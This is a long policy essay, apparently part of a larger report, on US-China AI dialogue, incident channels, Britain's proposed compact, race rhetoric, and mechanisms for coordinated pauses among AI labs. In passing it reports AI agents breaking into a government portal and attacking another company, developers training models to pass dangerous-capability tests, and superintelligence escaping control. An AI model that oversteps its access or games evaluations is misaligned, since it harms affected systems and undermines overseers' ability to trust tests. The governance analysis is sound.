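The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

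The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that the United States and China had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and had held several preparatory exchanges on the agenda and attendees. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the September session. English-language reports do not make clear whether the November meeting took place, and neither government appears to have announced a result.

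This kind of silence doesn't necessarily mean failure, because two delegations in one room can confirm things to each other without a public announcement, like the pairs in the Rome experiment. But AI companies are not in the room. If Chinese officials described how they test models before release, American companies would learn of it only through their own government, and would have no way of knowing what Chinese companies had learned in return. Even successful private talks would therefore leave the companies' expectations unchanged.

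The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, eight days before the planned round, produced a promise of closer cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

### How an incident channel could work

The channel has been compared to the Cold War's "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify a call or how much each side would have to disclose. Several specialists told VOA what a working version would need.

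Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an obvious trigger for one government to notify the other would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other systems in the other country. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent already got into a government health data portal. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and said that anything touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

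The channel is useful because it helps governments tell accidents from deliberate attacks. Suppose an AI agent from one country damages a hospital network in the other, and the victim first puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 percent. After an accident, the responsible government would use the channel before the victim had traced the source in, say, 60 percent of cases. An attacker might do so in 5 percent, because reporting early means giving up the chance of going undetected. If the victim receives such a report, its estimate of a deliberate attack falls to about 3 percent.

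If no call comes, the estimate rises to about 50 percent. Silence would not have been evidence of an attack without a channel, but once one exists, a government that fails to call looks more like an attacker, even if its company hid the incident or its officials were still arguing about the threshold. A badly run channel could therefore do harm, and how well it runs depends on Triolo's requirements of domestic reporting, an agreed threshold and staff. He added that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A government that fears exposing its intelligence methods will call late or not at all.

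A government can report every accident promptly and still push its labs to train as fast as they can. But the reporting channel can stop one side from mistaking the other's recklessness for aggression, which would make restraint much harder to agree on afterwards.

### Burnham's compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed the most ambitious text so far. He told the UN in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles, a few hours after Trump had told the same assembly that America would encourage the technology and not rein it in. On 30 November he went further before a committee of MPs. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his proposal that governments should rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems. He wants them to agree on four guardrails:

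- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and hopes to make this a "Manchester Compact". Burnham gave his speech on the day Amodei's second essay came out, two days after speaking to Amodei and Hassabis. He was responding in part to a warning from the AI Security Institute. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but thought that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

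The phrase "human control" has a promising history. Xi has used it about AI in general, Bessent has used something close to it about military operations, and Burnham has made it the core of a treaty-like text. Burnham's first guardrail also comes closer to defining it than Xi or Bessent has, because a developer could in principle show that it can detect a misbehaving model and shut it down. The other three guardrails overlap with measures that OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted. None of the four guardrails limits how fast a company may train its models.

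The G20 includes both the United States and China, so other governments can learn more there about what the two will accept than they can from the Finnish and Norwegian initiative. But the G20 usually works by consensus, and the United States has already asked it not to govern AI. If Burnham writes a text mild enough for Washington to sign, other governments will learn as little from the signature as they did from the one in Delhi. If he writes a strong one, he risks a public refusal, which would lower expectations further. The Finnish and Norwegian initiative avoids this problem by leaving out the reluctant governments, but that also leaves out most frontier labs.

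Timing is a second difficulty. The Manchester summit is due on 27 and 28 November 2027. By Amodei's September estimate of when a swarm of agents could become dangerous, the compact might arrive after the event it is meant to prevent. The institute's technical standards are due before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and governments could use them without waiting for a compact.

Britain has some influence of its own. Its institute tests American models, it has offered that expertise to other countries, and officials have threatened to legislate if companies aren't transparent. This gives Burnham something to trade that the signatories of most declarations lack.

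### Would either side slow down?

Sceptics of these texts can point to what the governments did and said around the same time. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips that companies rent in overseas data centres. The day after the meeting, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, then added, "Whoever wins SI wins". Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs had to keep their lead. A government that believes the winner takes everything has the payoffs of a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

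Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. In his view, America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That makes agreement difficult, because the leader fears that a pause would make it lose its lead, and the follower suspects that the leader wants to lock in its advantage. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, described the American aim in similar terms, as managing risks jointly while Washington keeps its technological advantage.

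The other view is that a channel matters most before the governments are ready to use it for difficult talks. McGuire himself said that dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the danger and what it can do within its own system. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could support later cooperation. If an accident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack spread from one country to the other, the two governments would have officials who had already met, and perhaps an agreed way to contact each other.

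The evidence for this view is weak because the talks are only a few months old. They are also vulnerable because trade officials run them as part of the tariff negotiations, and the truce in those negotiations expires in January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could end too, though the danger they concern would remain. The Geneva talks of 2024 produced so little of lasting use that the two governments had to start again two years later.

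MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend keeping the dialogue narrow. Senior officials and technical experts from both sides would exchange technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. The agenda would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, which would protect the talks from the disputes most likely to end them. But a deal on the speed of AI development would probably depend on those subjects, because China is unlikely to discuss slower training if it cannot also discuss the chips it wants to train with.

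As the sceptics say, no text so far has limited anyone's pace, and the record of signatures gives little reason to expect the next one to. But talks can affect the race without mentioning pace. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, students mostly broke their pledges unless they knew where the danger began. If American and Chinese experts used the same tests for dangerous capabilities, both governments would have a better idea of where the danger from AI began, and each would know that the other did too.

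Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is therefore the most promising item on the agenda, ahead of the agreed sentences about human control. The exchange would need to go beyond describing methods. Each government would be reporting on its own companies' models, and a government hiding a dangerous model would also send reassuring results.

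## Can public statements also entrench racing?

Joint racing and joint restraint are both equilibria of the two-lab game, so a public message can lead the labs to either one. If a government announces that the country must win the AI race, every lab hears it and knows that its rivals heard it too. Suppose a lab was 70 percent sure that its rival would show restraint, just above the 2/3 it needs to show restraint itself. Its confidence might then fall below 2/3 and lead it to race, although it has learned nothing new about the danger.

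Talk of racing may also be easier to believe than talk of restraint. Any lab in that game does better if its rival restrains, so any lab might promise restraint to encourage its rival to do the same. But no lab gains by falsely announcing that it will race, because that only makes its rival race too. Outside the game, though, a president may promise victory to please voters, a company may do so to please investors, and the side that is ahead may exaggerate its determination to make the other give up. Rivals should therefore discount talk of racing somewhat.

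### Why a public mistake does more harm

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model people who want to choose a number that is right and also close to the numbers that others choose. Everyone sees the same public message, and each person has a private estimate. Let α be the precision of the public message, which is one divided by the variance of its errors, and β the precision of each private estimate. The weight that people put on matching one another is r, between 0 and 1. Each person's best choice is then

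(α × public message + (1 − r)β × private estimate) / (α + (1 − r)β).

Someone with no wish to match others (r = 0) would weigh the public statement and their private estimate by precision alone. Wanting to match others makes people put less weight on their private estimate.

Suppose many labs are deciding how many months of safety work to do before training their next models. Each lab's own research gives the right number, 10. A government report, which the labs consider as precise as their own research, gives 2. With r = 3/4, each lab puts a weight of 0.8 on the report and 0.2 on its own research, so every lab does 3.6 months of safety work. With r = 0, each would do 6. With r = 3/4 again, if the report had correctly given 10 and one lab's own research had wrongly given 2, that lab would do 8.4 months and the others 10.

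When labs predict one another's guesses, they can reasonably give a public report more weight than their own research. The head of one lab splits the difference between the report's estimate of 2 months and her own research, which points to 10, and guesses 6. She assumes that the other labs' research points to about 6 and that they split the difference with the report too, so she expects their average guess to be 4. By the same reasoning, she expects them to think that the average guess is 3. Each further step moves closer to 2, because the report is the only evidence she knows they all have.

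The next table gives the average squared error of the labs' choices, on a scale where labs relying only on their own research score 1.

| Precision of the public message, relative to a private estimate | Labs that want to match (r = 3/4) | Labs that don't (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No public message | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Equal | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Twice as precise | 0.41 | 0.33 |

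A poor public message leaves labs that want to match one another worse informed, in effect, than no message would, though labs that ignore one another can only benefit from it.

### Svensson's reply

The economist Lars Svensson (2006), replying under the same title, accepted the model but argued that it favours publicity. Making a public message more precise does harm only if people care more about matching one another than about being right (r above 1/2) and the message is less than 1/8 as precise as a private estimate. That limit applies at r = 3/4, and at other values the message has to be even less precise. If the two are equally precise, people are always better off with the public message than without it. Svensson thought central banks, the case economists had in mind, were very unlikely to be that badly informed, since they spend far more on data than any private forecaster.

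Morris, Shin and Tong accepted his conclusions in their reply but pointed out that when r is close to 1, a public message must be quite precise to be better than silence. At r = 0.95, it must be at least 90 percent as precise as a private estimate.

They also dropped the assumption that public and private errors are unrelated, because people sometimes share a mistaken conventional wisdom. In their example, a central bank can publish its best estimate, which partly repeats the public's own mistake, or a cruder estimate from an independent source. If the bank's first source contains the shared mistake in full, the best estimate has half the error variance of the cruder one, but people who rely on it have an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for the cruder one. Svensson thought a milder version was more sensible, and in that version publishing the best estimate helps.

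Svensson's defence of central banks applies only partly to governments talking about AI. Washington has intelligence that companies lack on whether China is racing, but the labs probably know much more than officials do about how dangerous the next model is, so a slogan about winning could well fall below the 1/8 limit. Officials and executives also read the same analysts and newspapers, so a government's account of Chinese intentions may repeat a mistake the labs already make, and the labs may take it for confirmation. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that Morris and Shin's warning becomes considerably stronger when the speaker can also act on the economy directly, as governments can.

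The analogy has a limit, because in Morris and Shin's model matching benefits individuals but not society as a whole, whereas everyone gains if labs match one another in restraint. So the extra weight people give to public messages is useful when a message favours restraint and harmful when it favours racing.

### What Washington has said

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration made racing official policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had "Winning the Race" in its title. The plan said that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Heads of labs had used similar language. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both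 said that a more democratic world depends on democracies winning the race against authoritarian states, and OpenAI opposed some copyright rules on the grounds that they would harm American prospects against China.

The heads of four labs endorsed a slower pace on 12 September 2026. On 14 September, Trump rejected the idea for the third time in three days, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, added, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," and claimed that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. In another post, which gave Business Today's *Don't kill the Golden Goose* its title, he attributed the backlash against AI to America's large lead.

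Trump also said in his posts that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and had stopped them from doing harmful things. A lab could take that as a warning to be careful, but a rival country would find nothing in the posts to suggest that Washington might slow down.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a study of how governments and AI firms use this language, calls its effect the "Regulation Sacrifice". If the main goal is to outrun an adversary, any rule that slows domestic companies seems to help that adversary. The study focuses on the United States but finds the same framing in China. International initiatives then shrink to unenforceable statements of principle.

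Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, had warned about this years earlier in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which distinguishes the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. The risks they consider include companies cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They also suggest that researchers could help by describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation. In a 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that beliefs matter, and that a race for general AI might begin once the technology seemed imminent and the leader's position seemed unassailable (slides published by the Future of Life Institute, 2019).

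### What Beijing has said, and how each side read the other

Chinese officials have mostly described AI as a field for cooperation. Xi Jinping has called for keeping it under human control, and his government supports a leading role for the UN. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as fiction and in important respects still is. According to the quoted passage, nearly all promoters of the stronger versions are Westerners, many of whom stand to gain from investment or looser rules, and the actual race to general AI is mainly between American companies.

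China is still competing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh counted its announced ambition to lead the world in AI among the real changes behind the rhetoric. *The three main doctrines* also cites reports that the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan in investment and, from Reuters, that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. A country can want to lead in AI products without racing to superintelligence, but an American official who already expects a race may not see the difference. China's cooperative language is not strong evidence of restraint, because a government that planned to race would also want its rival to slow down.

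Each side has interpreted calls for restraint as moves in the race. Trump treated critics of AI as helping China. Beijing objected to the part of Amodei's September essay that proposed keeping advanced chips from China. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* reports that the Foreign Ministry called for cooperation over confrontation and rejected attempts to curb China's technology. Global Times accused Amodei of a "Cold War" mentality and said restricting China could make AI harder to govern. Amodei had proposed pacing and chip controls in the same text, so Chinese readers could reasonably wonder which he cared about more.

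Whether American race talk has made China race is less clear. Werner (2024) argued in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that an us-versus-them framing wins government support at home but gives China a reason to join a risky arms race. A group of Cambridge essayists, summarised in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, likewise argue that the framing is powerful mainly because it can become self-fulfilling.

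But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", nearly two years after the Manhattan Project proposal and more than a year after the Action Plan. The rhetoric had not visibly provoked China by October 2026, but it may work slowly, and the judgement comes from Western scholars who argue against racing and can't see Chinese plans directly. The effect in the United States is easier to see, because American officials openly cite the race when they argue against limits.

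### When a call for restraint fails in public

Appeals for restraint might entrench racing, because everyone sees when they fail. The 2023 pause letter produced no pause, and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. A rival who had been hoping for restraint could lower p after each failure, and would know that others had seen it too.

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival would join a slowdown. A willing rival responds visibly to a public call 60 percent of the time, and an unwilling one 10 percent of the time. The table shows the lab's estimate after repeated calls, assuming the rival's attitude never changes.

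| What has happened so far | Lab's estimate now | Estimate if the rival responds to the next call |
|---|---|---|
| No calls yet | 50% | 86% |
| One failed call | 31% | 73% |
| Two failed calls | 16% | 54% |

In the two-lab game, a lab restrains only if it is more than 2/3 confident that its rival will too. After two failures, a response that would have persuaded the lab to restrain at the start no longer does.

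The same example shows why this is a weak argument against making a first call. At 50 percent the lab was going to race anyway, so a failed call doesn't change what it does that day, while a successful one could bring about restraint. The risk is greater when rivals are already holding back and a failed call could shake their confidence. How much rivals learn from a failed call also depends on how likely it was to succeed. If even willing rivals would have responded only 5 percent of the time, and unwilling ones 1 percent, silence lowers the estimate only from 50 to 49 percent. Few people are likely to have expected every lab to stop training within weeks of the 2023 letter, so rivals probably learned little from its failure.

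There is little evidence that failed calls for restraint entrench racing. In some of the stag hunt experiments with messages, early rounds shaped later ones, which fits the argument. The record of the AI race fits it less well. Three years after the pause letter failed, Amodei and Altman, who had not signed it, publicly endorsed a slower pace, though by then the models were far stronger and some had attacked another company. Trump's rejections in September 2026 are a clearer case of a call provoking a public refusal, but his administration had already published its aims in the Action Plan.

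### When a warning advertises the prize

Publicly warning that AI could become immensely powerful also suggests that whoever controls it could gain that power. The 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objects to such warnings. It argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, encourages investment in technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them, but it does not measure these effects.

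Suppose a warning convinces two labs that the winner will gain more than they had thought, which raises the payoff from racing alone from 3 to 3.5. Each lab must then be at least 4/5 confident that the other will show restraint before it does so itself, up from 2/3. If the payoff from racing alone rises above 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. But if it stays at 3.5 and the warning also convinces the labs that joint racing is more dangerous, lowering the payoff from joint racing from 2 to 1, the required confidence falls back to 2/3. The net effect depends on which part of the message the labs believe.

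The history of the labs gives the argument some support. The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic feared that others would build powerful AI carelessly, so warnings about the technology helped bring two of the leading competitors into the race. Trump has also taken up the word "superintelligence", which others had used to warn that nobody could safely build it, and says that whoever wins it wins. But officials had other reasons to value AI, including what the products could already do and what the companies told investors, so the warnings may have added little.

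A successful warning could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so underestimate the danger of losing control. But they think this dismissal may also make policymakers less likely to attack a rival's AI programme. A government that took the idea seriously might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, particularly if it could see that the rival's systems were rapidly improving themselves. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' role-played races, the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI.

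Rendall and colleagues' warning is harder to mistake for an advertisement, because they say that a superintelligence that escaped control could itself become the dominant power, so the country that builds it first may win nothing. The statement that the lab heads signed in 2023 mentioned extinction but did not say that the winner of the race would face it too. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who fears that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead, would need to believe that the winner is also at risk before the warning gave him a reason to slow down.

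## What would a statement need for rivals to act on it?

A lab head who becomes convinced that even the winner of the race is in danger may still keep racing. She may fear that nobody will follow her if she slows down, or be unsure exactly what her rivals have promised. She may have no way to check whether they are keeping their promises, or her lawyers may tell her that an agreement would be illegal. A statement alone removes none of these obstacles, but people have designed remedies for each.

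### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

Conditional commitments, such as Eisenhower's offer to stop nuclear tests unless the Soviet Union resumed them, address the fear of acting alone. An assurance contract is a conditional commitment that binds its signers only once enough people have signed. Crowdfunding websites work this way when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

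In the four-lab game, restraint pays only if all four labs restrain. Suppose a law firm holds a contract for them. If all four have signed by 1 March, none of them will train a model above a stated size from 1 April to 30 June. Otherwise the contract lapses and they go on racing. If labs keep any contract that has taken effect, Lab A's payoffs are:

| How many of the other three sign | Lab A signs | Lab A doesn't sign |
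|---|---|---|
| None, one or two | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 4 | 2 |

Signing can't hurt Lab A, and it helps if the other three sign. Even if signing lowered a lab's payoff by 0.1 because it worried investors, it would still be worthwhile if there were more than a 5 percent chance that the other three would sign. Restraint without a contract is worthwhile only with a 67 percent chance that all three others will restrain themselves.

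Suppose each lab instead promised to stop if the others did. All four could then keep racing without breaking their word, because none would have stopped. The contract avoids this by making the signatures the condition and setting a date on which everyone stops.

The number of signatures required also matters. If the contract took effect with three, those three labs could stop while the fourth raced, and each would get 0. Requiring all four removes that danger but gives every lab a veto. If each lab independently has an 80 percent chance of signing, the chance that all four sign is 41 percent. A contract among four American labs also gives no protection against a fifth lab, in China, that could spoil their restraint by itself.

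If nothing forces the labs to keep the contract, they are back in the original game once the fourth lab signs. A lab that intends to race would sign too, since it gets 3 if the others stop and 2 if the contract lapses. A lab gives up little by signing, which makes the contract easy to join but also makes a signature weak evidence that the lab will keep its word.

It helps if the labs can see a breach and respond. Let f be the share of the pause that passes before the others notice a breach, after which all four race for the rest of the period. A lab that stops while a rival cheats then gets 2(1 − f) instead of 0. A lab that cheats on three honest rivals gets 3f + 2(1 − f), or 2 + f. If P is the chance that all three rivals keep the contract, stopping is the better choice when

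4P + 2(1 − f)(1 − P) > (2 + f)P + 2(1 − P),

which simplifies to P > 2f / (2 + f).

| Share of the pause before others notice a breach | Required chance that all three rivals comply | Required chance for each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 67% | 87% |
| Half | 40% | 74% |
| A quarter | 22% | 61% |
| A tenth | 10% | 46% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume a cheating lab keeps no head start once the others resume. They also show why the contract has to define the promised act. If four labs sign a contract to "pace" their development, nobody can tell when one has broken it, and they stay in the top row of the table. A limit on the size of training runs moves them to a lower row if someone can measure the runs.

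### Marchers and lab chiefs

The clearest real assurance contract in the AI debate covers marchers rather than labs. The *March to Stop Superintelligence*, organised by campaigners behind the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks people to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The campaigners will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, because a small one "can send the wrong message". By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1 percent of the target. In August the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international pause, was still inviting pledges on the same terms.

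The page's designer, who describes the idea in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, doubts that small protests are worth the effort. But a pledge commits nobody to travel until the 100,000th person signs, so the fear of marching in a small crowd can't explain the low number of pledges. An assurance contract can only bring together people who already want something, so for the number to grow, more people would have to hear about the march or want the treaty enough to go.

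Another campaign wants every lab's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other lab does the same. On 21 March 2026 its supporters marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to demand this. According to the event page by Stop The AI Race (2026), Hassabis said at Davos that he would be open to it, and the same commitment had been the main demand of the group's protest at Google DeepMind the previous September. It is impossible to tell whether that protest influenced him. In February more than 300 people had marched in London with a similar demand, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

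After a second San Francisco march in July, Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would not have joined a protest against AI in general, but was impressed by the "elegance" of this demand. The demand is also easy to grant, because a lab chief can agree to it without giving anything up.

In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to slow down or pause if its leading rivals did the same and the labs could check on one another. Fortune (2026) called a joint pause unlikely, noting that three of the main labs were approaching stock-market listings and that Anthropic had filed the paperwork for its own a week earlier. A company that expects its rivals never to stop loses nothing by making such a promise. The promise also depends on what the other labs do, not on what they sign, so every lab could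 make it and keep racing without breaking it.

According to Favaro and Clark, a credible pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The pause would also have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

### A pause that starts with a failed test

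Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, had already proposed answers to the questions about triggers and disputes. Their scheme, which they developed at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, relies on evaluations. These are tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as discover security holes in software or help to develop a biological weapon. It has five steps:

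1. Developers or outsiders test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models it has already released and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and take the same measures with their own similar models.
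4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the developers have met a safety standard, which Alaga and Schuett suggest making stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

A lab that joins this scheme promises to stop after a defined event, not to slow down now, and it doesn't know whose model will fail first. An agreed test would also give the labs a common threshold for danger, which half of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups lacked, although the test could be wrong. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

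OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work this summer after trouble with their own models. Under the scheme, if the labs had agreed to count the Hugging Face attack as a failed test, Google, Meta and xAI would have had to stop work on similar models too.

Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail the tests and which models count as similar, and a lab could use either gap to argue that its model is exempt. They also discuss ways to abuse the scheme, such as a leading lab dishonestly triggering a pause to hold up its rivals, or a developer training its models to pass the tests. Labs that keep improving their methods during a pause might leap ahead when it ends. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that fears of China catching up were overblown, partly because they expected any pause to be short and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. That argument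 is weaker now that Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most.

Alaga and Schuett compare four ways of running the scheme and favour a mutual auditor in the short term. Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, who tests all their frontier models, notifies every lab when a model fails and decides when they may resume. Each lab then has to trust one organisation instead of every rival. Alaga and Schuett think a pause would be harder to enforce with several auditors, because the auditors would have to agree on what counts as too dangerous. The White House accord asks each company to hire an external auditor, but it doesn't require them to share one and doesn't provide for a joint pause.

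### Seeing whether the others have stopped

Favaro and Clark think cheating is much harder to detect in AI than with earlier technologies. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many other uses, and a lab that carries on in secret could take the lead. They note that earlier inspection systems, such as the one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's proposal an "extremely complex process of AI arms control".

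The most concrete remedy so far is for labs to host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to do in September. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators could make pacing easier to sustain by revealing progress that a lab would otherwise hide.

In the earlier example of secret racing, joint pacing is worth 0.400 however long a rival would take to notice a breach. The value of cheating rises with that delay:

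| Delay before the rival notices, in the model's units of time | Value of cheating | Can pacing last? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | Just |
| 1 | 0.410 | No |

If its rival stood still, a racing firm would more than triple its profits in 0.61 units of time. The delay in seeing what a rival does decides the outcome only when the hazard is in a middle range. When the hazard is low enough, firms race even if they see everything immediately, and when it is high enough, they can sustain pacing however long the delay.

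An evaluator shortens the delay only if rivals learn what she finds. A lab could convince her that it was keeping its safety commitments while its rivals still didn't know how far along its next model was. Rivals would learn more if the labs shared an evaluator, or if each lab's evaluators published a few agreed facts, such as the date and size of its latest training run.

An evaluator also has to know that the model she tests is the one the lab uses. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested differed from the one OpenAI released. Alaga and Schuett suggest that computing suppliers could compare digital fingerprints of the weights of the tested model and the one in use. These suppliers could also write pauses into their contracts and cut off labs that don't pause, although that would not restrain a lab like Google, which owns its data centres.

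A rival that detects cheating must be able to respond to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing because each expects the other to race if it discovers a breach. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found that a similar threat did not help. In their model, two teams choose in each round whether to take safety precautions, which slow them down, until at least one of them wins a large prize. Careless teams risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, careful development would be better for society, but teams drift into carelessness. Adding teams that start carefully and then copy their rival's last move does not change the result.

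The difference probably comes from the prize. A team that has won has nothing to fear if a rival then speeds up, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model compete indefinitely and bear the consequences of any race they start. If some level of AI would give its owner a decisive and lasting lead, the threat to resume racing is weak and the labs need a real penalty. In Han and colleagues' model, careful teams can prevail throughout the conflict range if the prize is large enough and they can halt careless teams, even if they must halt themselves to do it. But penalties can also hold back development that would have been worth its risk.

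### When slowing down together breaks the law

Labs that agree to stop together, or to punish anyone who doesn't, may break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a leading example, and a joint pause looks much like one because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release their products.

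The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead assessed each of Alaga and Schuett's four versions in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though the public can apply pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The other labs, through penalties in a contract | High, because courts may condemn it per se |
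| Mutual auditor | An auditor whom every lab hires separately | Moderate, and easier to defend if the tests are objective |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | None, because the labs are obeying the law |

The legal risk is greatest where labs bind one another directly, as in an assurance contract, which is an agreement by design. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that commitments, verification and consequences for defectors would make a pause effective, but would also help prove that competitors had made an agreement.

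A court might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. Even so, a lab could face years of litigation and damages equal to three times the harm. State attorneys general could also sue even if federal officials decided not to.

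Public announcements are safer than private talks as long as each lab decides alone, because a Section 1 case requires an agreement. Alaga and Schuett advise labs to make their commitments without discussing them with one another, and not to mention plans to pause when they warn rivals about a dangerous capability. None of the four lab chiefs named a speed or a date in their public exchange on 12 September, so the exchange carried little risk by this standard but gave their rivals nothing to check.

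A conditional announcement is harder to judge. If Anthropic said it would stop on 1 April provided OpenAI did, and OpenAI then said it would, a plaintiff could argue that the two posts were an offer and an acceptance. Felstead sees a related problem in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing with a rival, but it could hardly "start assisting" one without the rival's consent, and a court might treat the arrangement as an agreement to limit output.

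Officials could reduce the risk by issuing guidance. Until 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and by June 2026 they had opened an inquiry into new ones. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. That explanation would reassure labs about federal enforcement, but states and private parties could still sue.

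Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires labs to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he considers it the least likely option in the near term. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies, since a few of them already dominate parts of the industry and could use safety as a cover for collusion.

### Can only a law do it?

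Critics of voluntary pledges can point to all of these difficulties. Alaga and Schuett themselves warn that if a highly profitable model emerges during a pause, a lab may care more about the money than about its reputation, and that a lab can break a contract and pay the damages. They rank voluntary pausing last of their four versions and think the law should eventually require labs to test their models and pause. Amodei had reached the same conclusion by November.

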